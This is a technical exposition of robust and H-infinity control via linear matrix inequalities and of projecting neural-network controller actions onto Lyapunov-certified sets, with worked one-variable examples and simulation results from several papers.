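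The gain of 2 only just satisfies the inequality, so a floating-point solver might return 1.99999999, which violates it. Requiring a slightly larger α leaves room for rounding error. The designer can then confirm that the inequality holds by computing the eigenvalues of the final matrix.

### Robust LQR

The LMI usually has many solutions, and the designer wants one that performs well. For the quadratic cost with weights Q and R, Donti and colleagues choose S and Y by solving

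minimise tr(QS) + tr(R^(1/2) Y S⁻¹ Yᵀ R^(1/2)) subject to the LMI.

The resulting policy is the robust LQR controller. The objective's second term looks nonlinear, but another Schur complement lets the solver minimise tr(X) in its place, subject to [X, R^(1/2)Y; YᵀR^(1/2), S] ⪰ 0.

To see what the objective measures, take any start with V(x(0)) ≤ 1. The certificate gives V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−αt), which is the same as saying that x(t)x(t)ᵀ ⪯ e^(−αt)S. Integrating the cost then gives

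J ≤ (1/α) · [tr(QS) + tr(RKSKᵀ)].

Since KSKᵀ = YS⁻¹Yᵀ, the bracketed expression equals the objective. Divided by α, it bounds the cost under every allowed disturbance from every initial state in the ellipsoid V ≤ 1. If μ = 1, it also bounds the total undisturbed cost from initial states at the columns of G.

Fixing μ is necessary because the solver could otherwise shrink the objective towards zero by multiplying S, Y and μ by the same small positive number, which preserves the LMI and leaves K unchanged. Donti and colleagues note that setting μ = 1 loses no generality.

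For the one-variable plant with Q = R = 1 and α = 1, the program returns a gain of about 3.42. The table compares it with two other gains and gives the cost as a multiple of x(0)².

| Policy | Gain k | Cost with w = 0 | Cost with w = 0.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gain certified for α = 1 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| Ordinary LQR | 2.41 | 2.41 | 3.73 |
| Robust LQR | 3.42 | 2.62 | 3.31 |

The cost of robust LQR is 9 per cent higher than that of ordinary LQR when there is no disturbance and 11 per cent lower under the worst one. No linear policy does better than 3.30 in the last column, so the approximate objective loses very little in this example. The choice of α matters more. As α approaches zero, the gain falls to about 2.56, close to that of ordinary LQR, and the worst-case cost rises to 3.56. Setting α high for fast convergence requires more control effort, with or without the disturbance.

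### Lists of models and steady disturbances

The polytopic description needs no S-procedure, because it has no w. The condition V̇ ≤ −αV must hold at each vertex, and the same change of variables gives

AᵢS + SAᵢᵀ + BᵢY + YᵀBᵢᵀ + αS ⪯ 0 for i = 1, …, L.

All L inequalities share one S and one Y. For the one-variable plant, the vertices 0.5 and 1.5 require k ≥ 1 and k ≥ 2, so the smallest valid k is again 2. The quadrotor's polytope needs 4,096 of these inequalities, whereas an NLDI always needs one. As a compromise, each uncertain number can have its own multiplier. The LMI then grows slowly as uncertain numbers are added and keeps them separate, but it may miss certificates that checking every vertex would find.

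A disturbance that doesn't vanish at the target needs a different condition. Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2026), in *LMI-Net*, derive one for ẋ = Ax + Gw with wᵀw ≤ 1, where A already includes the feedback. They require V̇ ≤ 0 whenever V ≥ 1, so that no trajectory can leave the ellipsoid V ≤ 1. The S-procedure now has two constraints, one on w and one on V, and giving both the multiplier α leads to

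[AᵀP + PA + αP, PG; GᵀP, −αI] ⪯ 0.

(The paper prints −αP in the first block, but the inequality that leads to the matrix has a plus sign.) The product αP contains two unknowns, so the designer tries a range of values for α and solves for P at each. For ẋ = −x + δw, the one-variable loop with k = 2 and a disturbance of size δ, the best value is α = 1, which gives the interval |x| ≤ δ, the same as the hand calculation.

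### H-infinity control

To keep the L2 gain at or below a chosen γ, with the quadratic cost as the output energy, Donti and colleagues require, for some σ > 0, that

V̇ + αV + σ(xᵀQx + uᵀRu − γ²‖w‖²) ≤ 0

for all x and w. Integrating over time and dropping the nonnegative terms in V gives

∫(xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt ≤ γ² ∫‖w‖² dt + V(x(0))/σ.

With V(x(0)) = 0, this is the required bound on the L2 gain. Setting w = 0 in the first inequality gives V̇ ≤ −αV, so the undisturbed loop is also exponentially stable. The steps used for the NLDI, with μ = 1/σ, lead to

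[AS + SAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ + αS + (μ/γ²)GGᵀ, SQ^(1/2), YᵀR^(1/2); Q^(1/2)S, −μI, 0; R^(1/2)Y, 0, −μI] ⪯ 0.

With μ fixed at 1, the quantity 1/γ² enters linearly, and the solver can maximise it to find the smallest provable L2 gain.

In the one-variable plant with Q = R = 1, the policy u = −kx has an L2 gain of √(1 + k²)/(k − 1), which is 2.24 for k = 2. Keeping this gain within a limit of γ = 2 requires k ≥ 2.22, and γ = 1.1 requires k ≥ 11.4. No k achieves γ = 1, because the output includes the control effort. Setting γ close to its minimum therefore produces very aggressive controllers, so designers usually choose a larger value.

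H-infinity control is also closely related to the norm-bounded problem. If the output is z = Cx + Du, then a quadratic V proves the NLDI stable for some α > 0 exactly when the L2 gain from w to z is below 1, meaning that z has less energy than the disturbance w. For the one-variable plant, z = 0.5x and the L2 gain is 0.5/(k − 1), which is below 1 when k exceeds 1.5, the same threshold for convergence found earlier.

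A nonlinear plant ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u + G(x)w can have the same kind of guarantee without a linear model. The policy that makes the left side of the H-infinity condition smallest, with α = 0 and σ = 1, is u = −½R⁻¹Bᵀ∇V, and the worst disturbance is w = Gᵀ∇V/(2γ²). Substituting both gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs inequality:

∇Vᵀf + xᵀQx − ¼∇VᵀBR⁻¹Bᵀ∇V + (1/(4γ²))∇VᵀGGᵀ∇V ≤ 0 for every x.

For a linear plant and V = xᵀPx, this reduces to a quadratic inequality in P. In general, the unknown is the function V itself, and the inequality constrains its slope at every state. A formula for V exists only in special cases, and solving for it numerically on a grid with 100 points per variable would require 10¹² values for the six-state quadrotor. Researchers have therefore used learning methods to approximate V, but an approximate V is not a certificate until its error is bounded. Some of these methods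 treat the controller and the disturbance as opponents in a game, as Donti and colleagues describe.

### Solving again at every state

A single linear policy has to work throughout the certified region, including at its edge. Model predictive control (MPC) avoids this requirement by optimising while the plant runs. At each time step it plans future actions from the current state, applies the first, measures the new state and plans again. In *Robust constrained model predictive control using linear matrix inequalities*, Kothare, Balakrishnan and Morari (1996) considered the main weakness of existing MPC designs to be that they could not deal explicitly with model uncertainty, so they included a description of that uncertainty in the optimisation.

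Their plan is a linear policy with a new K at every step. The solver minimises an upper bound on the worst-case future cost, subject to stability LMIs like those above and two further ones:

[1, xᵀ; x, S] ⪰ 0 and [S, Yᵀ; Y, ū²I] ⪰ 0.

By the Schur complement, the first constraint places the current state x inside the ellipsoid xᵀS⁻¹x ≤ 1. The second constraint keeps ‖Kx‖ at or below the actuator limit ū throughout that ellipsoid. Because the policy keeps the state inside the ellipsoid, the old solution still satisfies every constraint at the next step. Solving again therefore cannot raise the bound, which proves stability.

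In the one-variable plant with a motor limit of |u| ≤ 1 and a start at x = 0.5, solving the problem again continuously lowers the worst-case cost from 1.25 to 0.91. A fixed gain can't exceed 2 without breaking the limit at the start. A controller that keeps re-solving can raise the gain as the state shrinks, until it reaches 3.30, the best value against the worst disturbance. Most of this advantage comes from the motor limit, since without it a single gain of 3.30 would be the best linear choice at every state.

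The method must solve a semidefinite program at every time step, and the solve may fail. When that happened in their implementation, Donti and colleagues temporarily reverted to robust LQR. *Linear matrix inequalities and polyhedral invariant sets in constrained robust predictive control* describes the computational load of early work in this area as excessive. It also criticizes the early methods because they could plan only with state feedback and had no separate stretch of freely chosen actions at the start of the plan. It handles both problems by predicting with a larger system that includes the planned actions among its states.

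In *A Computationally Efficient Formulation of Robust Model Predictive Control*, Wan and Kothare move the optimisation offline. They compute a series of nested ellipsoids and a policy for each, so the running controller only has to find which ellipsoid contains the state. This greatly reduces online computation while preserving robust stability.

Tang and colleagues instead train a neural network to solve an LMI from the plant's matrices, for use when many similar plants need certificates. A final layer pushes the network's output towards the feasible set by alternately solving a system of linear equations and replacing negative eigenvalues with zero. In their tests, this satisfied the LMIs on new plants much more often than penalising violations during training did. The proof of convergence applies in the limit of many iterations, so if the layer stops after a fixed number, the eigenvalues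 should be checked before the result is used.

### When the solver finds no certificate

Sometimes no solution exists because no controller could work. Suppose the disturbance in ẋ = x + u + w grows with the action and not with the state, so that |w| ≤ δ|u|. An actuator whose strength is uncertain by a fraction δ behaves this way. With u = −kx, the worst disturbance cancels a fraction δ of the action, and

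V̇ = 2(1 − (1 − δ)k)x².

Requiring V̇ ≤ −V gives k ≥ 1.5/(1 − δ). The minimum gain is 3 for δ = 0.5 and 15 for δ = 0.9. No gain is enough once δ reaches 1, because the disturbance can then be w = −u, which leaves the unstable system ẋ = x. A neural-network controller would fail for the same reason. Guaranteeing stability then requires a better actuator or a tighter bound on the disturbance.

In other cases a policy does stabilise the plant, but no quadratic V can prove it. Suppose a policy produces a closed loop that may switch at any time between two linear models:

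A₁ = [−100, 0; 0, −1] and A₂ = [8, −9; 120, −18].

Every trajectory converges to the target, however the loop switches. The level sets of a quadratic V are ellipses, and both models would have to point inwards at every point of the same ellipse. No ellipse satisfies this. The proof uses two matrices without negative eigenvalues, Q₁ = [0.1, 3; 3, 90] and Q₂ = [2.7, 1; 1, 1], for which

A₁Q₁ + Q₁A₁ᵀ + A₂Q₂ + Q₂A₂ᵀ = [5.2, 2; 2, 24].

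V = xᵀPx cannot decrease under both models. If it did, multiplying the left side by P and taking the trace would give a negative number, but the same operation on the right side gives a positive number because the right side has only positive eigenvalues.

A slightly richer function succeeds:

V = max(14x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂², x₂²).

Its level set V ≤ 1 is an ellipse with the top and bottom cut off at |x₂| = 1; the full ellipse would reach |x₂| = 1.04. So a small change of shape can determine whether a proof exists. This difficulty never arises for a single linear model, because every stable linear system has a quadratic Lyapunov function. A stable LDI is only guaranteed to have some convex Lyapunov function, which can be computationally intractable to find.

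An LDI also lets the model change at every instant, so the LMI can be infeasible even for a plant that a controller could stabilize. For example, suppose ẋ = x + bu, where b is either 1 or −1 and never changes. A controller with memory could apply a small input, observe which way the state moves and use the right sign from then on. But the LDI ignores the fact that b is constant, and its polytope includes b = 0, where the input has no effect and no controller works, so the LMI is infeasible.

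The LMI search can also fail because it is restricted to linear policies. For some LDIs, a nonlinear policy makes a quadratic V decrease under every allowed disturbance, but no linear policy does. Because the search solves for K and P together, it cannot find such a V. A neural method that takes its P from the LMI therefore cannot start on such a plant, even if a suitable network exists. The designer can lower α, shrink the region to tighten the bounds, or use a method that searches for a different kind of certificate.

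## Correcting the network's action at every state

The linear policy u = Kx comes with a proof of stability, but its action is always proportional to the state. Donti and colleagues keep the Lyapunov function V from that proof and let a neural network propose actions. At every state, the controller computes the set of actions that make V fall fast enough under the worst disturbance. If the network's action is in the set, the controller applies it; otherwise, it applies the nearest action in the set.

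In the one-variable plant with V = x² and α = 1, V̇ can be as large as 3x² + 2xu, so the requirement V̇ ≤ −V becomes xu ≤ −2x². At x = 1, this allows every action u ≤ −2. The correction changes a proposed action of −1.2 to −2 and leaves a proposed action of −3 unchanged.

This leaves room to improve on robust LQR, which has a gain of 3.42 in this example. The ordinary LQR gain, 2.41, gives the lowest cost without disturbances, and the rule allows it because it exceeds 2. The network could therefore learn the ordinary LQR policy and keep the guarantee, or it could learn a nonlinear policy whose action satisfies the rule at every state.

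### The allowed actions for each plant model

For a fixed state x, let C(x) be the set of actions u for which V̇ ≤ −αV under every allowed disturbance. The controller projects the network's proposed action û onto C(x), replacing it with the nearest point in the set. Because x is known when the controller acts, the only unknown is u. The shape of C(x) depends on how the disturbance is modeled.

For the NLDI and V = xᵀPx,

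V̇ = 2xᵀP(Ax + Bu) + 2xᵀPGw.

The last term is largest when w points along GᵀPx and has its full length ‖Cx + Du‖. The set C(x) therefore contains the actions that satisfy

2‖GᵀPx‖ ‖Cx + Du‖ ≤ −2xᵀPBu − xᵀ(2PA + αP)x.

The left side is the length of a vector that is linear in u plus a constant, and the right side is also linear in u plus a constant, so the inequality is a second-order cone constraint. Its solutions form a convex set, so the nearest point is unique and a solver can find it reliably. Donti and colleagues divide both sides by 2‖GᵀPx‖, but the undivided form also works at states where that number is zero.

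When the disturbance grows with the action, C(x) can exclude strong actions as well as weak ones. Suppose ẋ = u + w with |w| ≤ |x + 1.25u| and α = 1. At x = 1, the allowed actions run from −2 to −0.67. The disturbance must be zero at u = −0.8, but each further unit of push allows 1.25 more units of disturbance, which can more than cancel the added push.

If D = 0, the disturbance bound does not depend on the action, and the constraint becomes linear:

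ηᵀu ≤ ζ, with η = 2BᵀPx and ζ = −xᵀ(2PA + αP)x − 2‖GᵀPx‖ ‖Cx‖.

The allowed actions now fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The shortest way back to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, which here means along η. The projection is therefore

u = û − ReLU((ηᵀû − ζ)/(ηᵀη)) η,

where ReLU(a) is a when a is positive and zero otherwise. Neural networks already use this function between their layers, so the projection costs almost nothing to compute. In the one-variable plant at x = 1, η = 2 and ζ = −4. For û = −1.2 the ReLU returns 0.4, which shifts the action by 0.8 to −2. For û = −3 its argument is −0.5, so it returns zero.

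The PLDI gives one half-space for each vertex:

2xᵀPBᵢu ≤ −xᵀ(2PAᵢ + αP)x for i = 1, …, L.

An action must satisfy the constraints from all the vertices. At x = 1, the vertices 0.5 and 1.5 of the one-variable plant require u ≤ −1 and u ≤ −2, so the combined constraint is again u ≤ −2. In general, finding the nearest action that satisfies every constraint requires solving a small quadratic program. But if every vertex has the same B, all the boundaries are parallel and only the tightest one matters. This is the case for the quadrotor, whose thrust enters the equations linearly. Correcting its action therefore takes a comparison of 4,096 numbers, one per vertex, and a single ReLU.

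For H-infinity control, each action must satisfy the inequality behind the earlier LMI:

V̇ + αV + σ(xᵀQx + uᵀRu − γ²‖w‖²) ≤ 0 for every w.

There is no limit on w, but the term −σγ²‖w‖² makes very large disturbances harmless to the inequality. The worst one is w = GᵀPx/(σγ²), and substituting it gives

σuᵀRu + 2xᵀPBu + xᵀ(2PA + αP + σQ + PGGᵀP/(σγ²))x ≤ 0.

These actions fill an ellipsoid centred at −R⁻¹BᵀPx/σ. In the one-variable plant with P = 5, γ = 2 and the other constants equal to 1, the ellipsoid at x = 1 is the interval from −6.66 to −3.34. Stronger actions fail because the output limited by the L2 gain includes control effort. Donti and colleagues state their theorem for σ = 1, so P must come from an LMI solved with σ = 1.

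### Why an allowed action always exists

The projection onto C(x) requires C(x) to be nonempty. Solving the LMI for P also gives a gain K and guarantees that V̇ ≤ −αV under u = Kx at every state and for every allowed disturbance. This inequality is the condition for Kx to belong to C(x), so C(x) is never empty.

This also limits the size of the correction. The controller picks the nearest allowed action, and Kx is allowed, so the correction is at most ‖û − Kx‖. Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points, and it leaves Kx unchanged, so the final action is no farther from Kx than the proposal û. Donti and colleagues build the proposal as û = Kx + π̃(x), where π̃ is the trained network. Both the correction and the final action's distance from Kx are then at most ‖π̃(x)‖, so a designer can limit them by limiting the network's output.

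The ReLU formula divides by ηᵀη, which is zero wherever BᵀPx = 0. At such a state, no action affects the rate at which V changes. Since Kx satisfies the constraint and ηᵀKx = 0, ζ cannot be negative, so every action is allowed. For example, for the upright pendulum with V = θ² + (θ + θ̇)², η is zero when θ̇ = −θ. The pendulum is then already returning to upright, and V̇ = −2V whatever torque the motor applies.

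Software still has to handle these states separately, because the formula can produce zero divided by zero. Applying Kx whenever η is tiny is safer than the common fix of adding a small constant to the denominator. Kx is always allowed, whereas the added constant would make every correction slightly too short.

The constraint excludes no actions at the target, x = 0, because V and V̇ are both zero there whatever the action. If the network proposes a push of 0.5 at the target, the controller applies it and the state starts to leave. The projection then forces a push back. An ideal continuous controller would hold the state in place, but a real one, which updates at intervals, would make it jitter. The theorems of Donti and colleagues do not rule this out. A simple remedy is to subtract π̃(0) from the network's output at every state. The final action then fades to zero as the state approaches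 the target, because it differs from Kx by at most the norm of the corrected output.

### Training through the projection

Donti and colleagues make the projection the last layer of the network and train with it in place, rather than adding it after training, so that the network learns which actions the plant will actually receive. Gradient-based training then needs the derivative of the final action with respect to the network's proposed action.

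For a half-space, this derivative is the identity when the proposal is allowed, so the gradient passes through unchanged. When the layer corrects a proposal, the derivative is I − ηηᵀ/(ηᵀη), which removes the part of the gradient along η. With several actuators, the network can still learn how to move along the boundary, but with only one, the gradient becomes zero. At x = 1 in the one-variable plant, for example, proposals of −1.2 and −1.3 both become −2, so a small change in the proposal has no effect on the cost. A network that started with u = −1.2x everywhere would therefore never learn the better action, −2.41x. Starting from Kx helps to avoid this because the first proposals are then close to an action that the projection accepts.

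The general second-order cone has no such formula, so Donti and colleagues wrote their own solver for it. They express the constraint as Hu + h ∈ F, where F is the cone of vectors whose last entry is at least as large as the length of the remaining entries. The solver looks for a vector of multipliers ν. It repeatedly takes a gradient step and projects the result back onto F, which does have a formula. At the solution,

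ν = Proj_F(ν − (HHᵀν + Hû + h)/L) and u = û + Hᵀν,

where L is the largest eigenvalue of HHᵀ.

Implicit differentiation uses only the final equation, so it avoids storing every step of the solver, which differentiating through those steps would require. If û changes slightly, ν must change so that the two sides stay equal. This requirement is a linear system that gives the derivative of ν with respect to û. The same system gives the derivatives with respect to H and h, which training also needs because H and h depend on the current state, which depends on earlier actions.

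A solver that stops after finitely many steps may return an action slightly outside C(x). The controller can check the inequality and, if it fails, move the action towards Kx until the inequality holds. The cone solver also takes time. On synthetic plants, gradient training with a known model took 26 minutes without projection, 31 minutes with the ReLU projection and 221 minutes with the cone solver.

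Donti and colleagues trained the projected network in two ways. The first, which requires the simulator's equations, simulates a batch of 20 trajectories, adds up the cost and backpropagates through the plant's equations, the projection and the network. The second uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that explores by adding random noise to its actions. PPO does not require the equations, although the projection still needs the matrices that define the disturbance bound. The noise has to be added before the projection, because adding it afterwards could push an allowed action out of C(x).

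The proof of stability does not depend on the network's weights, so it holds whether the network is untrained, badly trained or partway through training. It holds even if the weights change while the plant is running. Switching between two stable controllers can produce an unstable system, but here the same V decreases under every version of the network, so it keeps decreasing through the switches. In the simulations of Donti and colleagues, the projected policies stayed stable throughout training, whereas the unprojected ones soon became unstable under adversarial disturbances.

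Learning on a real machine is therefore possible in principle, provided the model's bounds are correct and the controller acts fast enough to approximate continuous time.

### What the projection cannot do

The network can only use policies that make the baseline's V decrease, which excludes some good policies. For the pendulum, with its bound fitted for angles up to 1 radian and the decay rate α = 0.84 from the earlier table, the projection requires u ≤ −1 at θ = 0.5 with no velocity. A push of −0.6 would start the pendulum back towards upright, but the projection rejects it because V would not fall fast enough. At the same angle, when the pendulum is already returning at θ̇ = −0.3, the limit relaxes to u ≤ −0.14, while the linear policy still pushes with −0.4. The network's freedom therefore depends on the state and the choice of V.

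A smaller α allows the network a wider range of actions but lowers the guaranteed rate of convergence. In the one-variable plant at x = 1, the upper limit on the action is −(3 + α)/2, so lowering α from 1 to 0.1 moves it from −2 to −1.55. The designer can keep the P computed for a large α and use a smaller α in the projection, because actions that meet the stricter requirement also meet the looser one.

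Changing the Lyapunov function V requires a different method. Wei and colleagues learn V together with the controller, which removes the dependence on a linear baseline. They then have to verify the learned function over the whole region, which the projection does not require.

The projection also needs the true state. If a sensor reads 0.5 when the one-variable plant is at x = 1, the controller accepts u = −1. The worst disturbance then gives ẋ = 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the state moves away from the target even though the constraint holds at the measured state.

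The published sets do not include the limits of a real motor. Even the H-infinity ellipsoid grows with the state, so it can contain actions the motor cannot produce. Clipping the action after the projection can take it out of C(x), so the limits have to be part of the set. C(x) is certain to contain an action within the motor's limits wherever Kx respects them. The LMI of Kothare and colleagues can ensure that Kx does so throughout a level set of V, which the state then never leaves.

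### Larger sets for polynomial plants

The H-infinity set above assumes linear dynamics. *Non-Linear H∞ Robustness Guarantees for Neural Network Policies* (Urieli, 2024) proposes a version for plants with polynomial dynamics. Urieli argues that assuming linear dynamics restricts the network unnecessarily and may leave a nonlinear plant unstable. This criticism applies to the H-infinity version of the earlier method. The NLDI and PLDI versions do cover nonlinear plants, but they allow fewer actions because they treat the nonlinear terms as uncertainty.

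The one-variable plant with an extra cubic term illustrates both problems. With P = 5 and γ = 2 as before, the linear set at x = 1 runs from −6.66 to −3.34. If the true plant is ẋ = x − x³ + u + w, the cubic term helps pull the state back, and including it widens the set to run from −8.57 to −1.43. If the term is +x³ instead, the linear set includes dangerous actions. At x = 2 it contains u = −7, but the undisturbed plant then has ẋ = 2 + 8 − 7 = 3, so the state moves away from the target.

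*Vehicle Control Systems Including Neural Network Control Policies with Non-Linear H-Infinity Robustness* (2026), a patent application on this approach, writes the dynamics in terms of all monomials up to some degree, such as x₁, x₁x₂ and x₂³. The Hamilton–Jacobi inequality then becomes a matrix inequality whose entries are polynomials in the state. A solver tries to write the relevant polynomial as a sum of squares, which would prove that it is never negative. This requires only semidefinite programming. The resulting set is still quadratic in the action, so the existing cone projection works without change.

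Problem size is a serious limitation. A plant with six states has 83 nonconstant monomials up to degree three, so P grows from a 6 × 6 matrix to an 83 × 83 one. The search can also fail on a valid inequality, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares.

The application also suggests fitting the polynomial to data when the equations are unknown, which again requires a bound on the fitting error. It proposes choosing γ by training networks at several values, for example from 0.1 to 1, and comparing them. Suitable values depend on the plant and the cost. In the one-variable plant with Q = R = 1, the L2 gain always exceeds 1, so every value in that range would fail.

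There is still no evidence that the larger sets improve performance. In 2024, Urieli described the experiments as ongoing, and the patent application, published in January 2026, reports no experiments.

### Projecting the certificate instead of the action

LMI-Net, which Tang and colleagues train to solve LMIs, also ends in a projection layer, but the layer corrects the matrices that determine K and P instead of an action. The resulting controller is a linear policy, u = Kx, that runs without a neural network.

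The layer's alternating steps are a form of Douglas–Rachford splitting, a method for finding a point in the intersection of two convex sets. Implicit differentiation again supplies the gradients. The proof guarantees convergence only in the limit of infinitely many iterations, so stopping after a fixed number may leave the LMI violated.

In tests, the network was trained with 500 iterations on plants with two states and one actuator, and the number of iterations was then varied without retraining. The table gives the share of plants for which the result violated the LMI. The second group of plants was more unstable than the training plants.

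| Method | Violations, training plants | Violations, more unstable plants | Time per plant, more unstable group (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty during training, no projection | 46.6% | 79.2% | 0.006 |
| LMI-Net, 500 iterations | 3.2% | 14.6% | 0.33 |
| LMI-Net, 2,000 iterations | 0.6% | 5.6% | 1.32 |
| LMI-Net, 4,000 iterations | 0.0% | 3.4% | 2.63 |
| Conventional solver | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.07 |

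A loop can be stable even if its LMI is violated. With 1,000 or more iterations, every controller from LMI-Net stabilised its undisturbed plant, whereas the penalty-trained network destabilised 56.7 per cent of the more unstable plants. But a controller whose certificate fails has no guarantee against disturbances.

For a single plant, the conventional solver is better, since a few milliseconds of design time rarely matter. If a plant's model changes often, a controller that projects actions could take each new P from LMI-Net, but replacing V during operation weakens the stability argument. The new V may be large at a state where the old V had become small, so stability under repeated replacements needs a separate proof.

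### Keeping a safe way back

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents PS2-RL, a method that projects actions so that the state stays inside a region the designer specifies, such as the space below a ceiling, and every action stays within the actuator limits. PS2-RL does not guarantee convergence to a target, and it assumes a known model without disturbances.

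PS2-RL relies on a backup policy that can bring the plant to a small base set around a resting point. Inside the base set, a linear controller with a quadratic Lyapunov function keeps the plant safe indefinitely. At each step, the controller simulates the backup policy from the current state over a fixed horizon and computes how the simulated path would shift if the current action changed. The projection then allows only actions after which the backup policy can still reach the base set safely. The constraints are linear in the action, so the projection is a quadratic program. The backup action always satisfies them, just as Kx always belongs to C(x).

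Suppose the one-variable plant has no disturbance and a motor limit of |u| ≤ 1. The policy u = −2x stays within the limit for |x| ≤ 0.5, which can serve as the base set. A backup that pushes at full strength reaches this set within one time unit from any start with |x| ≤ 0.82, while one that pushes with a force of 0.9 does so only from |x| ≤ 0.75. A better backup therefore enlarges the region where the network may operate.

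The same example shows how ignoring disturbances can lead to failure. The method classifies x = 0.8 as recoverable. If the disturbance w = 0.5x then appears, even the maximum control input gives ẋ = 0.8 − 1 + 0.4 = 0.2, and the state diverges.

Yun and colleagues train the backup policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the base set quickly and none for runs that leave the safe region. The learned backup needs no certificate, because the controller checks it by simulation each time. If the backup performs badly, the certified region shrinks, but the guarantee still holds inside it. The proof assumes that the plant starts in that region, that the controller updates fast enough, and that it checks the simulated path at close enough intervals.

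In Yun and colleagues' main test, a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables had to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling. With PS2-RL, the quadrotor stayed below the ceiling in all 10,000 episodes. Its position error was 0.59 metres with the learned backup and 1.34 metres with a hand-designed one. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, and training the task policy took nearly 13 hours. They leave uncertain dynamics and tests on real hardware to future work.

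They also trained a network without the projection layer and attached the layer afterwards. Every episode was safe, but the tracking error was 41 to 45 per cent higher than when they trained the network through the layer. When they removed the layer from a network trained through it, no episode was safe, because the network had learned to propose actions that only the projection made safe.

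## Testing average cost and worst-case behaviour

A projected network should control the plant at lower cost than a robust linear controller in ordinary conditions, and it should keep the plant stable under every allowed disturbance. No theorem guarantees the lower cost, so it has to be measured. Stability is proved only for an ideal controller that acts continuously, so the software has to be tested too. Donti and colleagues tested both claims in simulation on seven systems.

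### The systems and the adversary

Five of the systems are NLDIs. Two of these have random matrices, five state variables and three actuators, with D = 0 in only one of them. The other three are the cart-pole, the planar quadrotor and a microgrid, a small power network in which the controller sets the currents of a storage device and a solar inverter. The two systems that are not NLDIs are a random PLDI with three vertices and a random linear plant for H-infinity control. Every episode has 200 time steps, or 10 seconds for the cart-pole, 4 for the quadrotor and 2 for the rest. Each cost is an average over 50 episodes.

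Donti and colleagues test each controller on two versions of the plant. In the original version, the disturbance is not tailored to the controller. On the random NLDIs, for example, it comes from a neural network with random weights, scaled to satisfy the bound. In the adversarial version, they train a separate neural network to output the disturbance w for each controller, because a disturbance that harms one controller may not harm another. Every 10 steps, gradient ascent adjusts this network to maximise the cost over the next 40 steps, subject to ‖w‖ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖.

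The one-variable plant shows why this works better than random pushes. Let the adversary use w = θx with |θ| ≤ 0.5, and let the policy be u = −kx. With Q = R = 1, the cost is

J = (1 + k²)/(2(k − 1 − θ)) · x(0)²

as long as θ < k − 1. The cost rises with θ, so every gradient step increases θ. Against u = −2x, the adversary stops at its limit of 0.5, where the cost is 5 times x(0)². Against u = −1.2x, the cost grows without bound as θ approaches 0.2, and the adversary has found a failure that random pushes almost never reveal.

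With more variables, gradient ascent can stop at a disturbance that is worst only among its neighbours. The 40-step horizon covers 2 seconds on the cart-pole but only 0.4 seconds on the microgrid, so the search can also miss a disturbance that slowly builds up an oscillation. Each adversarial cost is therefore a lower bound on the true worst-case cost.

Donti and colleagues call a controller unstable when its cost is orders of magnitude larger than the other controllers' costs. They chose each system's time step to make episodes long enough for the non-robust controllers to fail, while still approximating continuous time. The number of failures among those controllers therefore depends partly on this choice.

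### Lower average cost, mixed worst-case cost

The table gives the average cost under the original dynamics, followed by the cost under the adversary. Costs are comparable only within a row. Plain PPO is the network without the projection. RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning) trains a network against an adversary but provides no guarantees about the network's behaviour.

| System | Robust LQR | Projected PPO | Plain PPO | RARL |
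|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random NLDI, D = 0 | 253 / 1009 | 33 / 2321 | 21 / unstable | 27 / unstable |
| Random NLDI, D ≠ 0 | 199 / 1900 | 80 / 1669 | 82 / unstable | 147 / unstable |
| Cart-pole | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 | 7.2 / 172.1 | 8.3 / 41.2 |
| Quadrotor | 13.8 / 64.8 | 8.3 / 26.5 | 7.7 / 137.6 | 12.2 / 63.1 |
| Microgrid | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.91 | 0.61 / unstable | 0.67 / 2.17 |
| Random PLDI | 19.2 / 43.3 | 10.2 / 16.1 | 8.0 / unstable | 15.8 / unstable |
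| Random H-infinity plant | 165 / 206 | 125 / 158 | 114 / 143 | 115 / 145 |

The projected network has a lower average cost than robust LQR on every system, and it never became unstable. On the cart-pole, its adversarial cost is also much lower, at 16.3 against 42.2 for robust LQR. But its adversarial cost is higher on the microgrid (8.91 against 0.99) and on the random NLDI with D = 0 (2321 against 1009). These higher costs don't violate the guarantee, which covers stability but not worst-case cost.

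The inequality V̇ ≤ −αV limits how long the state can stay far from the target, but it doesn't limit the control effort, which also counts towards the cost. In the one-variable plant, u = −20x satisfies the inequality easily, but its worst-case cost is 10.8x(0)², compared with 3.31x(0)² for robust LQR. A policy can also lower the average cost while raising the worst-case cost, as the gain of 2 does compared with robust LQR. Training on ordinary disturbances favours such policies, and the projection does not exclude them.

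The training algorithm alone can substantially change the worst-case cost. On the cart-pole, the projected network trained by gradient descent through the plant's equations had an adversarial cost of 50.0, three times that of the projected network trained with PPO, although both had the same P and the same sets of allowed actions.

A designer who needs a limit on cost can derive one by restricting the network. Suppose its correction to the linear policy satisfies ‖π̃(x)‖ ≤ c‖x‖. The final action is then at most (‖K‖ + c)‖x‖ in size, and integrating the decay of V gives

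J ≤ [‖Q‖ + ‖R‖(‖K‖ + c)²] · V(x(0)) / (α λ_min(P)),

where λ_min(P) is the smallest eigenvalue of P. The bound holds under every allowed disturbance, but it is loose. In the one-variable plant with the robust LQR gain of 3.42 and c = 1, it gives 20.5 times x(0)², while the true worst case is at most 3.73. The H-infinity version of the projection also limits the cost, in terms of the disturbance's energy.

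Enforcing the guarantee tends to raise average cost in ordinary conditions. Plain PPO matches or beats projected PPO on this measure in six of the seven systems, usually by a modest margin. The gap is wider for the networks trained through the plant's equations, where adding the projection raises average cost from 3.6 to 9.7 on the cart-pole and from 15 to 69 on the random NLDI with D ≠ 0.

The H-infinity experiment is weak evidence for the projection. No controller became unstable as the disturbance limit fell from about 8 to about 1 over the episode, and an unprojected network had the lowest cost under both versions of the plant, at 88 and 112.

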